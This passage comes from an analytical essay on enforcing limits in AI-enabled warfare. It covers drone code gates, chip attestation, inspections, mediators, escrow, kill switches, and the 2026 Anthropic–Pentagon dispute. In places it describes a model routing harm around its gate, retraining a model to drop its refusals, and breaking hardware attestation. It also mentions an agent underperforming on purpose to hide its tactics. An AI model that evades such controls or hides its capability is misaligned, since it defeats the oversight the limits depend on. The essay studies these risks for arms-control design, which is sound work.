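The gate can also enforce some fleet-wide limits. If the limit is 100 strikes a day and A has 50 drones, each gate can allow two a day, and the fleet stays within the limit even if the drones lose contact with each other. This makes the fleet less flexible, because the quota of any drone A loses goes unused.

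A gate cannot check what it cannot measure. If the limit allows only military targets, the gate has to rely on a network or a person to determine whether a bus carries soldiers, and the proof then shows only that the weapon will not fire unless the answer is yes. The gate also does not check the combined effect of strikes, so ten strikes that each meet the conditions might together cut off a city's water. The model may also be able to do harm without going through the gate, for example by sending coordinates to an artillery crew.

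### Whether the drones run that code

Attestation addresses the problem that sank program equilibrium in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem, where a player shows one program and runs another. A common form works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for the public key that matches it.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. This is a short number that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed a single character.
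3. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read. The random number shows that the answer is new and not a recording.

Cloud companies already sell a way to verify which software a remote machine is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists this as one of three things that a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, is supposed to provide. The other two are keeping data secret and preventing tampering, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the protection slows AI models by less than 7 percent. Researchers have broken such protections, for instance by timing how fast a processor fetches data from memory.

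Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks that this technology is probably good enough for commercial AI but would not rely on it against a determined United States or China. Its makers designed it for business customers. In war, the side with a motive to cheat has the chip in its own laboratory and can take as long as it likes to cut it open. If A extracted one secret key, it could use an ordinary computer to sign whatever fingerprint B hoped to see. B must also trust the manufacturer. China, for example, would be relying on an American company's signature. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the main weaknesses of checks built into chips.

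One proposed remedy is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Engineers would attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that shows or resists tampering, and the processor would check the chip's work against rules both sides had agreed on. Baker and colleagues say some versions could be added to existing chips, though the strongest would need redesigned hardware. Patell and Guest cite an estimate by FlexHEG's designers that the technology might take several years to develop.

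Meanwhile, inspectors can visit data centers in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible now, except at the highest grade of assurance, which requires inspectors to arrive at short notice, destroy sample chips to examine them and watch continuously for deception. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise expect access for inspectors to make up for much of the missing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the cable that links a computer cluster to the outside world, so that nobody has to trust the chips inside.

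These methods suit data centers. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could verify rules for data centers after about five years of serious effort, and that a crash program might cover a few key sites within a year. They rate the prospects for verifying rules for AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after the five years.

Part of the reason is the "software update problem." Suppose A has secretly reprogrammed 5 percent of its drones. If B checked the fingerprints of 59 drones picked at random, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one reprogrammed drone. But if A can update its drones by radio, a clean result is only weak evidence of what software they will be running a few hours later.

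Chips could block software that B has not approved. Harack and colleagues discuss two speculative designs, one in which a chip needs a license for each model it runs, and one that permanently ties a single model to a single device. The second design would rule out updates, which an army may need every few weeks to cope with new jamming. Licenses would allow updates but would let B block A's software fixes in the middle of a war. A military seems unlikely to accept either design for its main weapons, though it might for the few that its opponent fears most.

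Harack and colleagues also consider having each chip encrypt its model with a key that only that chip holds and that disappears if the chip loses power. B could then check a drone's fingerprint without being able to copy the model. Ideally, B could do this even with a crashed drone, which would let it test weapons that A had actually used. Harack and colleagues think something like this might be possible after several years of focused work.

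### What the inspectors are not shown

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that declared uses of AI follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They point out that a cheater will choose whichever kind of breach the inspectors are least likely to catch. In the first version of the limit game, suppose A gets 5 from cheating unless B discovers the breach in time, in which case both sides end up breaking the limit and A gets 1. If d is B's chance of discovering the breach in time, cheating gives A 5 − 4d on average, which is less than the 3 it gets from restraint only if d is above one half. Now suppose B would catch an altered drone 99 percent of the time but a secret one only 30 percent of the time. A would build secret drones and get 3.8 on average.

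A state can prove that it has a weapon by showing it, but proving that it has no others is much harder. Harack and colleagues suggest starting from the state's declaration, looking for evidence that doesn't fit it, and counting an input that any hidden system would need. For large AI models, that input is computing hardware. If a state owns 100,000 advanced chips and inspectors can account for the work of 97,000, any hidden project has at most 3,000, unless the state also makes chips in secret.

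Baker and colleagues base their whole scheme on this kind of accounting, and outline six largely independent ways to check it. Inspectors could use security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. They could also rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms for a related purpose, some meant specifically to find covert projects.

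Their accounting applies to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It might reveal a secret effort to train an AI commander, but a network that recognizes tanks can be small enough to train on a modest cluster and run inside a drone. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. The accounting therefore works better for systems that plan attacks than for those that carry them out. For the latter, B would have to rely on older arms control methods, such as satellites and factory visits.

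B also needs to know that the model it tested in March is the one A uses in June, because A could retrain the model to drop its refusals. Any retraining changes the model's fingerprint, so B can detect it on the machines it can reach. Fingerprints don't help with a copy that A took home before the inspection and retrained there, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a piece of data. A restraint that exists only in the weights is therefore weak evidence to an opponent, however well the model behaves in tests.

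#### Successors and designs

A restrained model may also help build its successor, so the guarantees that Patell and Guest consider would have to carry over from each system to the next. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of passing the restraint on intact, the chance of it surviving ten generations would be only about 60 percent, and AI developers now release new generations often.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving that each link holds. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action respects the limit, and wants to build a successor with the same rule. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to rely on the general principle that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent has to prove from those axioms that whatever can be proved from them is true, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent system.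 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. One way to avoid it is to give each successor weaker axioms than its parent, but the axioms eventually become too weak to be useful.

For a weapon, a gate avoids most of this difficulty. The proof about the gate still holds however often A replaces the model behind it, so B has to worry about succession only when A replaces the gate.

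But the gate does not restrict weapons that the model designs. A planning system could keep to its own limit while helping A's engineers design a missile that has no gate. To catch this, B would have to see what people use the system for. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do that in a data center. The computers record a fingerprint of every exchange with the model as it happens, and inspectors later choose a random sample to examine in full. A has already handed over the fingerprints by then, so if it rewrote an exchange, the new version would not match its fingerprint.

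Even an honest record would be hard to judge, because work on a lighter battery or a better control system looks much the same whether it is for an ambulance drone or a bomber. Patell and Guest note that hardware mechanisms such as FlexHEGs have the same weakness. B would have to inspect A's factories as well as its AI.

### Why a military may refuse inspection

Each of these checks gives the opponent information. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle like Fearon's, that an arms race, like a war, is a costly way to reach an outcome the two sides could have negotiated. They argue that the main obstacle to a deal is monitoring, which must reveal enough about a state's weapons to reassure its rival but not so much that the rival can exploit it.

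In the limit game, this can make a deal impossible. A verified limit gives A a payoff of 3 instead of 1, so A will refuse any inspection that it expects to lower its payoff by more than 2 by exposing its weaknesses. The limit holds only if B has at least a 50 percent chance of catching a secret breach. If each 10 percentage points of detection lowers A's payoff by 0.3, both sides can accept an inspection that catches between 50 and 67 percent of breaches. If each 10 points lowers it by 0.5, even the minimum of 50 percent lowers it by 2.5, and no inspection is acceptable to both.

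Harack and colleagues give examples of states that made this choice. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, in part because inspectors would have had to look closely at civilian biotechnology companies. Harack and colleagues think almost any design detail of an AI weapon could help an enemy build a countermeasure.

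Governments sometimes accept intrusive monitoring. In a later book, Vaynman argues that they become more willing to do so when domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, makes the future uncertain. Rivals that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive inspection, while those that had relied on informal understandings add an agreement with light monitoring.

It helps if the inspection measures only what the agreement covers. American inspectors checking the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one without opening the canister. The nearest equivalent for software is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a color-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. He puts them behind his back,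 switches them or not, then shows them to you again and asks whether he switched them. If you were guessing, you would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row, so after 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ in color, without learning which is red.

In principle, A could give B the fingerprint of its gate's code and a zero-knowledge proof that this code obeys the river limit, without showing B the code. A could likewise prove that a particular decision came from a particular network, but this is slow for large models. Harack and colleagues judge that only attestation is fast enough to use on a large scale today. Zero-knowledge proofs also don't show which file the drones run, so B would still need attestation for that.

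Inspection can also take place inside secure hardware. Harack proposes a neutral data center that both sides oversee. A runs its own computers in private, and they produce fingerprints of the data they process. Later A brings the data to the neutral site, whose computers check it against the fingerprints and run B's tests on it. Only the results leave the site. B can also keep its tests secret, so that A cannot train its systems to pass them. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a small version of such an exchange, with each keeping its own data private.

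Schlegel and Sun add the idea of an inspector that forgets. Their example is a buyer who wants to examine a secret before paying for it, when the seller would give the secret away by showing it. An AI agent in a trusted execution environment could examine the secret, report whether it is worth the price, and then delete what it saw, with attestation as evidence of the deletion. A military could let such an agent read all its code, tell the enemy only whether the limit is there, and forget the rest, which no human inspector can promise to do.

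Even a yes-or-no test result can reveal sensitive information. If B writes the tests in secret, one of them might check whether the drone ignores a certain radio frequency. A will want to read the tests first, and B will not want to show them. They could compromise by limiting how many results B receives, or by having each test return a single verdict on the whole fleet. All of this depends on hardware that neither side can secretly open, and in 2026 nobody can guarantee that a great power could not do so.

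Another approach is to delay inspection until secrecy matters less. Harack and colleagues describe a proposal in which each weapon logs what it did and why, and sends out only a fingerprint of the log. After the war, A shows the logs to neutral analysts, who use the fingerprints to verify that A has not edited them. A can combine the fingerprints of many weapons into one, which hides how many it has. The method needs little new technology, but it can deter a breach only if A expects to be held accountable, and it cannot help a victim that the breach destroys.

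None of these techniques can conceal the limit itself, since that is what A wants B to know. Once B is sure that A's drones will turn back at the river, it can put its artillery on the north bank. In the Korean War, enemy fighters exploited the American limit in the same way by flying from Chinese airfields just across the Yalu.

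## Third parties that hold or enforce a limit

Fearon's gunslingers could make peace if they had a sheriff. States have no sheriff, but a weaker third party can still help two enemies keep a limit by doing any of five narrower jobs.

| Job | What the third party must be able to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the code | Read A's program and check that A's weapons run it | A fools it, or it leaks A's secrets |
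| Judge a breach | Find out what happened and decide whether it broke the limit | The evidence is unclear, or the judges take sides |
| Hold a deposit | Keep something A values out of A's reach | A takes it back by force |
| Hold a key | Refuse to unlock a weapon | A builds a way round the lock |
| Punish | Impose a cost on A | It lacks the strength or the will |

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in 1953 relied on the first two jobs. It barred both sides from building up their arsenals in Korea, and a commission of four neutral nations was to inspect the ports where new weapons might arrive. Each side had nominated two of the four nations, which often disagreed about what their inspectors saw. The North obstructed inspections, and the American-led command sent the inspectors in the South away in 1956. Two years later the United States stationed nuclear weapons there. The commission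 could not penalize either side for these actions.

### A mediator that acts for both sides

Game theorists have a formal model of a third party, which Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz called a mediator. Players can let it act for them according to a plan that everyone knows in advance. As *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates the definition, the plan specifies a joint strategy for every group of players that might delegate. The mediator has no power over players who don't delegate.

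In the limit game, the mediator could keep the limit for both agents if both delegate to it, and break the limit on one agent's behalf if only that agent delegates. The table shows A's payoffs.

| | B delegates | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **A keeps the limit** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **A breaks it** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating never gives A less than the alternatives, whatever B does. If both delegate, each gets 3 and neither gains by switching. Delegation achieves the same conditional restraint as programs like CliqueBot, without requiring A and B to read each other's code.

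Language models seem to understand the arrangement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games of this general kind, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without outside help, the models consistently failed to cooperate. The paper then compared repeated play with the same partner, reputations, mediators, and contracts in which players promise each other payments that depend on their actions. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among the more capable models. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when the partners varied.

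In these experiments, the software that runs the game also carries out the mediator's decisions. A mediator between two armies, A and B, would have to command the weapons that A handed over, and A could keep some back. If B refused to delegate, the mediator would also have to attack B on A's behalf, which few neutral countries would want to do.

### How large a deposit has to be

A third party needs to do less if its role is to hold deposits. Each agent leaves something with a neutral custodian, who returns it only if the agent keeps the limit. In the first version of the limit game, a forfeit of more than 2 is enough to deter a lone breach, but the result also depends on who forfeits and where the forfeited deposit goes. The table gives A's payoffs with a deposit worth 3.

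| Rule | Both keep the limit | A breaks it alone | B breaks it alone | Both break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Every breaker forfeits | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Only a lone breaker forfeits | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A lone breaker's deposit goes to the victim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If any side that breaks the limit forfeits its deposit, A does best to keep the limit whatever B does, but a victim that fights back loses its deposit too. Letting that victim keep its deposit turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each side still needs assurance that the other will keep the limit. Paying the victim the attacker's deposit makes keeping the limit the best choice again. But with a deposit worth 4, A would get 4 from being attacked and only 3 from peace, so it might provoke or stage an attack. No payment can compensate a state that the breach has destroyed.

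A forfeit has an advantage over retaliation because a custodian can still impose it after the victim has lost the ability to strike back. In the earlier example of secret drones, A got 3.8 on average by cheating, because B had only a 30 percent chance of discovering the drones in time. If A has left a deposit worth 1 with a custodian who has a 90 percent chance of eventually learning the truth, A's average from cheating falls to 2.9, which is less than A gets from restraint.

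An outsider can also promise its own money to agents that keep a limit. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes earlier work by Monderer and Tennenholtz in which an outsider promises payments that it never has to make. In the stag hunt, a rich ally could promise 2 to any agent that keeps the limit while the other breaks it. Each agent then does better by keeping the limit, whatever the other does, so both keep it and the ally pays nothing.

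Geffner and colleagues mainly study promises that players make to each other, which can backfire if there is no cap on them. In one example, two drivers head toward each other and each would like the other to swerve. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first is the only one to swerve. Swerving is now ruinous for the first driver, so the second has to swerve. A state could misuse a custodian in the same way, by depositing something it would forfeit if it ever gave up a territorial claim. Geffner and colleagues propose that players make promises in small, public steps and continue only while everyone agrees. They prove that, apart from some unusual cases, this can reach the outcomes with the highest total payoff that make every player better off than before. They compare it to disarmament in stages, where neither side gives up enough at once to invite an attack.

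### Escrow between states

Patell and Guest consider an escrow in which the United States would place valuable assets with an independent party and get them back only if it did not use a lead in AI to threaten its rivals' survival. In their model, this works if the assets are worth at least as much to the United States as the gain from exploiting its lead. Its rivals would not have to know whether American leaders were restrained or aggressive, because even aggressive leaders would do better to hold back.

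They see three difficulties. The first is when to return the deposit. If the custodian gives it back on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until the day after to break its commitment. One solution is never to return it, and to choose something the owner can use while the custodian holds it. AI chips are a good candidate. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country over which it has little control and run its models on them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy them. Another solution is to hold the deposit until some time after the United States reaches a certain level of AI, which would give its rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

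The host of chips kept abroad might copy the models that run on them, so the owner would probably send its less sensitive work there, and losing the chips would then hurt it less. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so the United States would have to keep shipping new ones, although its rivals could treat a halt in shipments as a warning.

Voters may not accept a deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government. AI might also make the country so rich that an amount that seems enormous today becomes trivial. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made up of things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. But the threat of losing artifacts seems unlikely to make a government call off a war it expects to win.

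Finally, a state strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might take the deposit back by force. The custodian could destroy the deposit when it saw the first attack, so the attacker would have to strike the victim and the custodian at once. Chips are easier to destroy than gold, since a host can wreck a data center quickly. But the custodian would have to be willing to anger a state that had just started a war. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to escrow today.

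### Assets that lock themselves

Their other proposal, automatic degradation, has no custodian. A mechanism would lock or destroy some important US assets, such as weapons, AI systems or financial infrastructure, if there were credible evidence that the United States had carried out a first strike. Their toy example is a kill switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centers. An active shield, by contrast, stays locked until the enemy attacks.

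A kill switch that disables data centers could reduce the gain from a breach as well as punish it, because the attack might depend on those data centers. For the same reason, a government would worry about losing them during a war it had started, or because of a false trigger. A temporary lock would make a mistake less harmful but would also deter less. Letting someone call off the punishment involves a similar trade-off. A dominant state could use the override to escape punishment, but without an override nobody could stop a mistaken shutdown.

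The state could also build new data centers without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that the trigger might cover this too, so that building one would shut down the data centers that have the switch. Since the switch would be on the state's territory, where its engineers could reach it, a rival would want strong evidence that it was still connected.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers as a precedent for an automatic penalty. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. Under Resolution 2231, any participant could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep the deal. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any of the five permanent members could veto that vote, so Russia could not use its own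 veto to stop sanctions from returning, as it could have done with a proposal for new ones.

The United States tried to use this mechanism, known as snapback, in August 2020. It had left the deal two years earlier but argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most of the Council rejected that claim, and the sanctions did not return.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, while the deal allowed 3.67 percent. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the Council's 15 votes. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China to delay the decision for six months also received four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

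Iran, Russia and China called this invalid. They argued that the three European states had broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift, and had not followed its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019 and that they had started the dispute procedure in 2020.

The trigger worked as intended. Iran's allies could not block it because it required only an accusation, not a judge's ruling. But this also left the two camps free to disagree about whether the accuser had the right to make the accusation. The resolution could restore the sanctions only on paper. Governments still had to search the ships and freeze the accounts, and Russia and China refused to recognize any duty to do so.

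### Keys in someone else's hands

Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, restrict the people who handle a weapon but not the state that has the code. The United States began installing them in the 1960s, starting with weapons in Europe, some of which it had assigned to allied forces. The locks also restricted those allied states, because only the United States could unlock the weapons, even when they were mounted on allied aircraft.

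Britain accepted a more visible version when it hosted 60 American Thor missiles from 1959 to 1963. Each launch required one key from a British officer and another from an American, so either government could prevent the other from using the missiles.

These arrangements were between allies, and the United States owned the warheads. For the river limit, A would have to give the key to its own drones to a neutral country or to B. A's engineers would still have the drones in their workshops and could replace the lock. A key-holder who refused to unlock the drones when A was under attack could also make A lose the war. As with chip licenses, A might therefore accept an outside key only for a few weapons, such as those it would use only in a first strike.

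### The developer as a third party

The company that supplies an AI model could also try to hold its government to a limit. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, showed how hard that is. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

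In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal in early March.

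The government argued mainly that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war, and objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibited use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a policy institute on the government's side, argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

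Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the statute, which concerns sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she doubted that it feared sabotage. The day after the date on the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic in an email about a draft contract, "we are very close here." By the time of the ruling, the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its main argument was that it did not trust the company.

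On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The government had told the court that the two designations were distinct actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if the product did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court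 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

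Anthropic did not intend its terms as a promise to America's enemies, and they would have been a poor one. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, so it could not detect or stop a breach. Its terms also covered only its own models, and Hegseth had told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

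To enforce the limit, Anthropic would have needed the power to monitor the military's use of Claude and to switch Claude off. Michael's memo described a similar danger, and Lin could dismiss the memo partly because Anthropic did not have that power. If it did, the worry would be reasonable, since an enemy might steal the switch or pressure the company. A developer that could hold its own government to a limit would therefore look to that government much like a saboteur. Unlike a custodian abroad, it would also be subject to that government's laws.

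### Limits on the strongest side

The Iran deal's penalty was much harder on the weaker side. The United States left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and the deal imposed no penalty on it. Iran's main response was to gradually stop observing its limits from 2019. UN sanctions could never have restrained the United States, because it can veto them. Patell and Guest expect that loss of reputation would also do little to restrain a state that AI has made dominant.

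A custodian can restrain a stronger agent if it can destroy the deposit faster than the agent can seize it. Several custodians would be harder to overpower or bribe than one. For example, A's most important data centers could lock every month unless three of five custodians in different countries sign a renewal. A would have to control three custodians to keep its data centers running after a breach, and B would have to corrupt three to lock them without cause. Cryptographers worked out in 1979 how to split a key this way, but the method applies only to what A has already put under the lock. The custodians would have to be in place before A became dominant, because afterwards A would have little reason to hand anything over.

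Without custodians, only the other states are left to enforce the limit. Together they might be strong enough to punish A even if none of them is alone. But sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so each would prefer to let the others do it. The enforcers therefore face a version of the limit game among themselves. They might need conditional commitments too, such as each pledging to impose sanctions if at least four others do.

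## Hidden or changing strength

A custodian or a lock makes a limit harder to break. How strong this enforcement has to be depends on how much better each side thinks it would do in an unlimited war. Two agents that both expect to do worse need very little. But each side hides its strength from the other, and the balance between them changes as they gain and lose weapons.

### When both sides prefer the limit

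Fearon's bargaining range can be adapted to show when a limit holds without enforcement. The version below is an illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose A and B are fighting within a limit over something worth 1. Let x be the share A expects to get if both keep the limit, and p the chance that A would win everything in an unlimited war. Let Δ be the extra damage an unlimited war would do to each side, in the same units.

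Breaking the limit is then worth p − Δ to A and 1 − p − Δ to B. As in Fearon's model, A is content if x ≥ p − Δ and B is content if x ≤ p + Δ, so neither side prefers to break the limit if

|p − x| ≤ Δ

A limit is therefore more likely to last if it leaves the likely result of the war roughly unchanged. Suppose Δ is 0.25 and A would win an unlimited war seven times in ten, mainly because of its missiles. A ban on missiles that leaves A with a share of 0.4 lowers its expected share by 0.3 and spares it only 0.25 in destruction, so A breaks the ban. A limit on area that leaves A with 0.65 is worth keeping. More destructive weapons also make limits easier to keep. Once Δ reaches 0.5, a limit that splits the prize evenly holds for any value of p.

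Surprise makes limits harder to keep. If breaking the limit first adds 0.1 to either side's chance of winning, x has to lie within Δ − 0.1 of p. If surprise adds more than Δ, no limit holds without enforcement.

In practice neither side knows p. Let pA be A's estimate of A's chance of winning and pB be B's estimate of the same chance. A keeps the limit if x ≥ pA − Δ and B keeps it if x ≤ pB + Δ, so some x satisfies both only if pA − pB ≤ 2Δ. If Δ is 0.25, a workable limit exists as long as pA exceeds pB by no more than 0.5.

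| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Shares for A that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | None |

In the first row, each side underestimates itself, so almost any limit works. In the last row, both sides are so confident that no limit works. The two sides can also disagree about x, because nobody knows in advance how a limited war will go. This disagreement would narrow the range further.

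### When the balance shifts

Suppose A and B have settled on a limit that gives A half the prize. Then A fields a new kind of drone, and both sides learn that p is now 0.9. They now agree on everything, but the limit fails because an unlimited war is worth 0.65 to A and the limit only 0.5. Both would still prefer some limit to an unlimited war, but it would have to give A at least 0.65. B could offer that by ceding ground or by letting A use a weapon it had agreed to hold back.

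If B sees the drones coming, it may not wait for them. Let A's chance of winning be p0 now and p1 next year. Next year A will insist on at least p1 − Δ, which leaves B with at most 1 − p1 + Δ. An unlimited war today is worth 1 − p0 − Δ to B. If B cares mainly about the long run, it does better to break the limit now if

p1 − p0 > 2Δ

The bound is the same as for disagreement, although here the two sides agree about everything. It also assumes that A will settle next year for the least it would accept. If A would instead demand the most that B would concede, any foreseeable rise in A's strength gives B a reason to attack first.

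Powell proves a more general result, that bargaining breaks down in war when power shifts between one period and the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. In the simplest case, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and state A's chance of winning is about to rise by D. If both states are patient, state B fights at once when D(1 − d) > d. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, B fights when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

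The balance of power between states usually shifts only as fast as they can manufacture weapons and recruit soldiers. A software update could improve a whole fleet overnight, so AI agents might face larger and faster shifts, with less warning.

### Reasons to look weak

In Fearon's model, states exaggerate their strength to get better terms, but a strong side may also want to look weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models a crisis in which a strong state gets a better deal if its opponent knows it is strong, but fights better if war comes as a surprise. When surprise is worth more than the better deal, the strong state behaves like a weak one during the negotiations. Slantchev's 2008 slides on the model use China's entry into the Korean War as the motivating case. China moved its troops into North Korea in secret, which Schelling found hard to explain, because the surprise brought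 "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence."

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a similar choice in long peacetime rivalries, between showing a secret capability for political gain and hiding it so that it will work in war. It finds that states are more likely to show a capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. An adversary could probably counter much of an AI agent's strength once it was revealed. If A's software wins by exploiting a flaw in B's radar, B can fix the flaw as soon as A reveals what the software does.

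Feigned weakness affects the stability condition in the same way as overconfidence. If A is hiding weapons that give it a 90 percent chance of winning while B believes A's chance is 30 percent, no limit satisfies both sides, and A cannot correct B without giving up the surprise.

Accepting a limit might itself show strength. Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, argues that a strong state can distinguish itself by deliberately making its forces less effective, and that this can reduce the risk of war without the state reducing its demands. The signal works if stronger states fight better under the handicap. Suppose a strong army would win 80 percent of the time with aircraft and 70 percent without them, while a weak one would drop from 50 percent to 20. The weak army would lose too much by grounding its aircraft as a bluff. Schelling's belligerents feared that an offer to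 limit the fighting would look like eagerness to quit, but under Reich's condition it would look like confidence. An army that is strong only because of its aircraft could not send this signal.

### What an opponent learns

Another old worry is that a side that accepts one demand will then face a larger one. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay 2013) quotes Pericles on this worry and shows that it need not come true. Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 1, and A has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost A 0.1 and B either 0.1 or 0.3, but A doesn't know which. B will accept a demand for 0.6 of the prize whatever its cost, but will accept a demand for 0.8 only if its cost is high. A demands 0.8 if it thinks a high cost is more likely than not. If B accepts, A learns that B's cost is high and can retract the offer and ask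 for more. A gains nothing by doing so, because 0.8 is already the most that a high-cost B would give up.

The result depends on negotiations being the only source of information. Fey and colleagues contrast it with a 2007 model by Fearon in which battles also reveal strength. In Fearon's model, a side has more reason to worry that what it gives away now will count against it in later offers.

Fighting within a limit reveals only some kinds of strength. Months of drone combat south of the river would show both sides how A's drones perform there, but very little about missiles that neither side has fired. So x could become well known while p stayed in doubt, and a side that had held back its best weapon could remain as optimistic as it was at the start. An agent might also fight below its ability inside the limit to keep its best tactics secret for an unlimited war.

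More information may not help. If two agents' true estimates leave no workable limit, they will fight sooner if they learn about each other faster, as Britain did in Powell's account of 1939.

### Showing strength on conditions

Letting the other side inspect one's strength does not always resolve disagreement about it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example in which it fails and prove that a more careful kind of disclosure would succeed.

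In the example, country 1 offers to split a territory with country 2, whose army may be strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would not risk a sneak attack if it had to guess the place, but inspectors who came to assess the army would also see the weak point. A strong country 2 may therefore prefer war to inspection.

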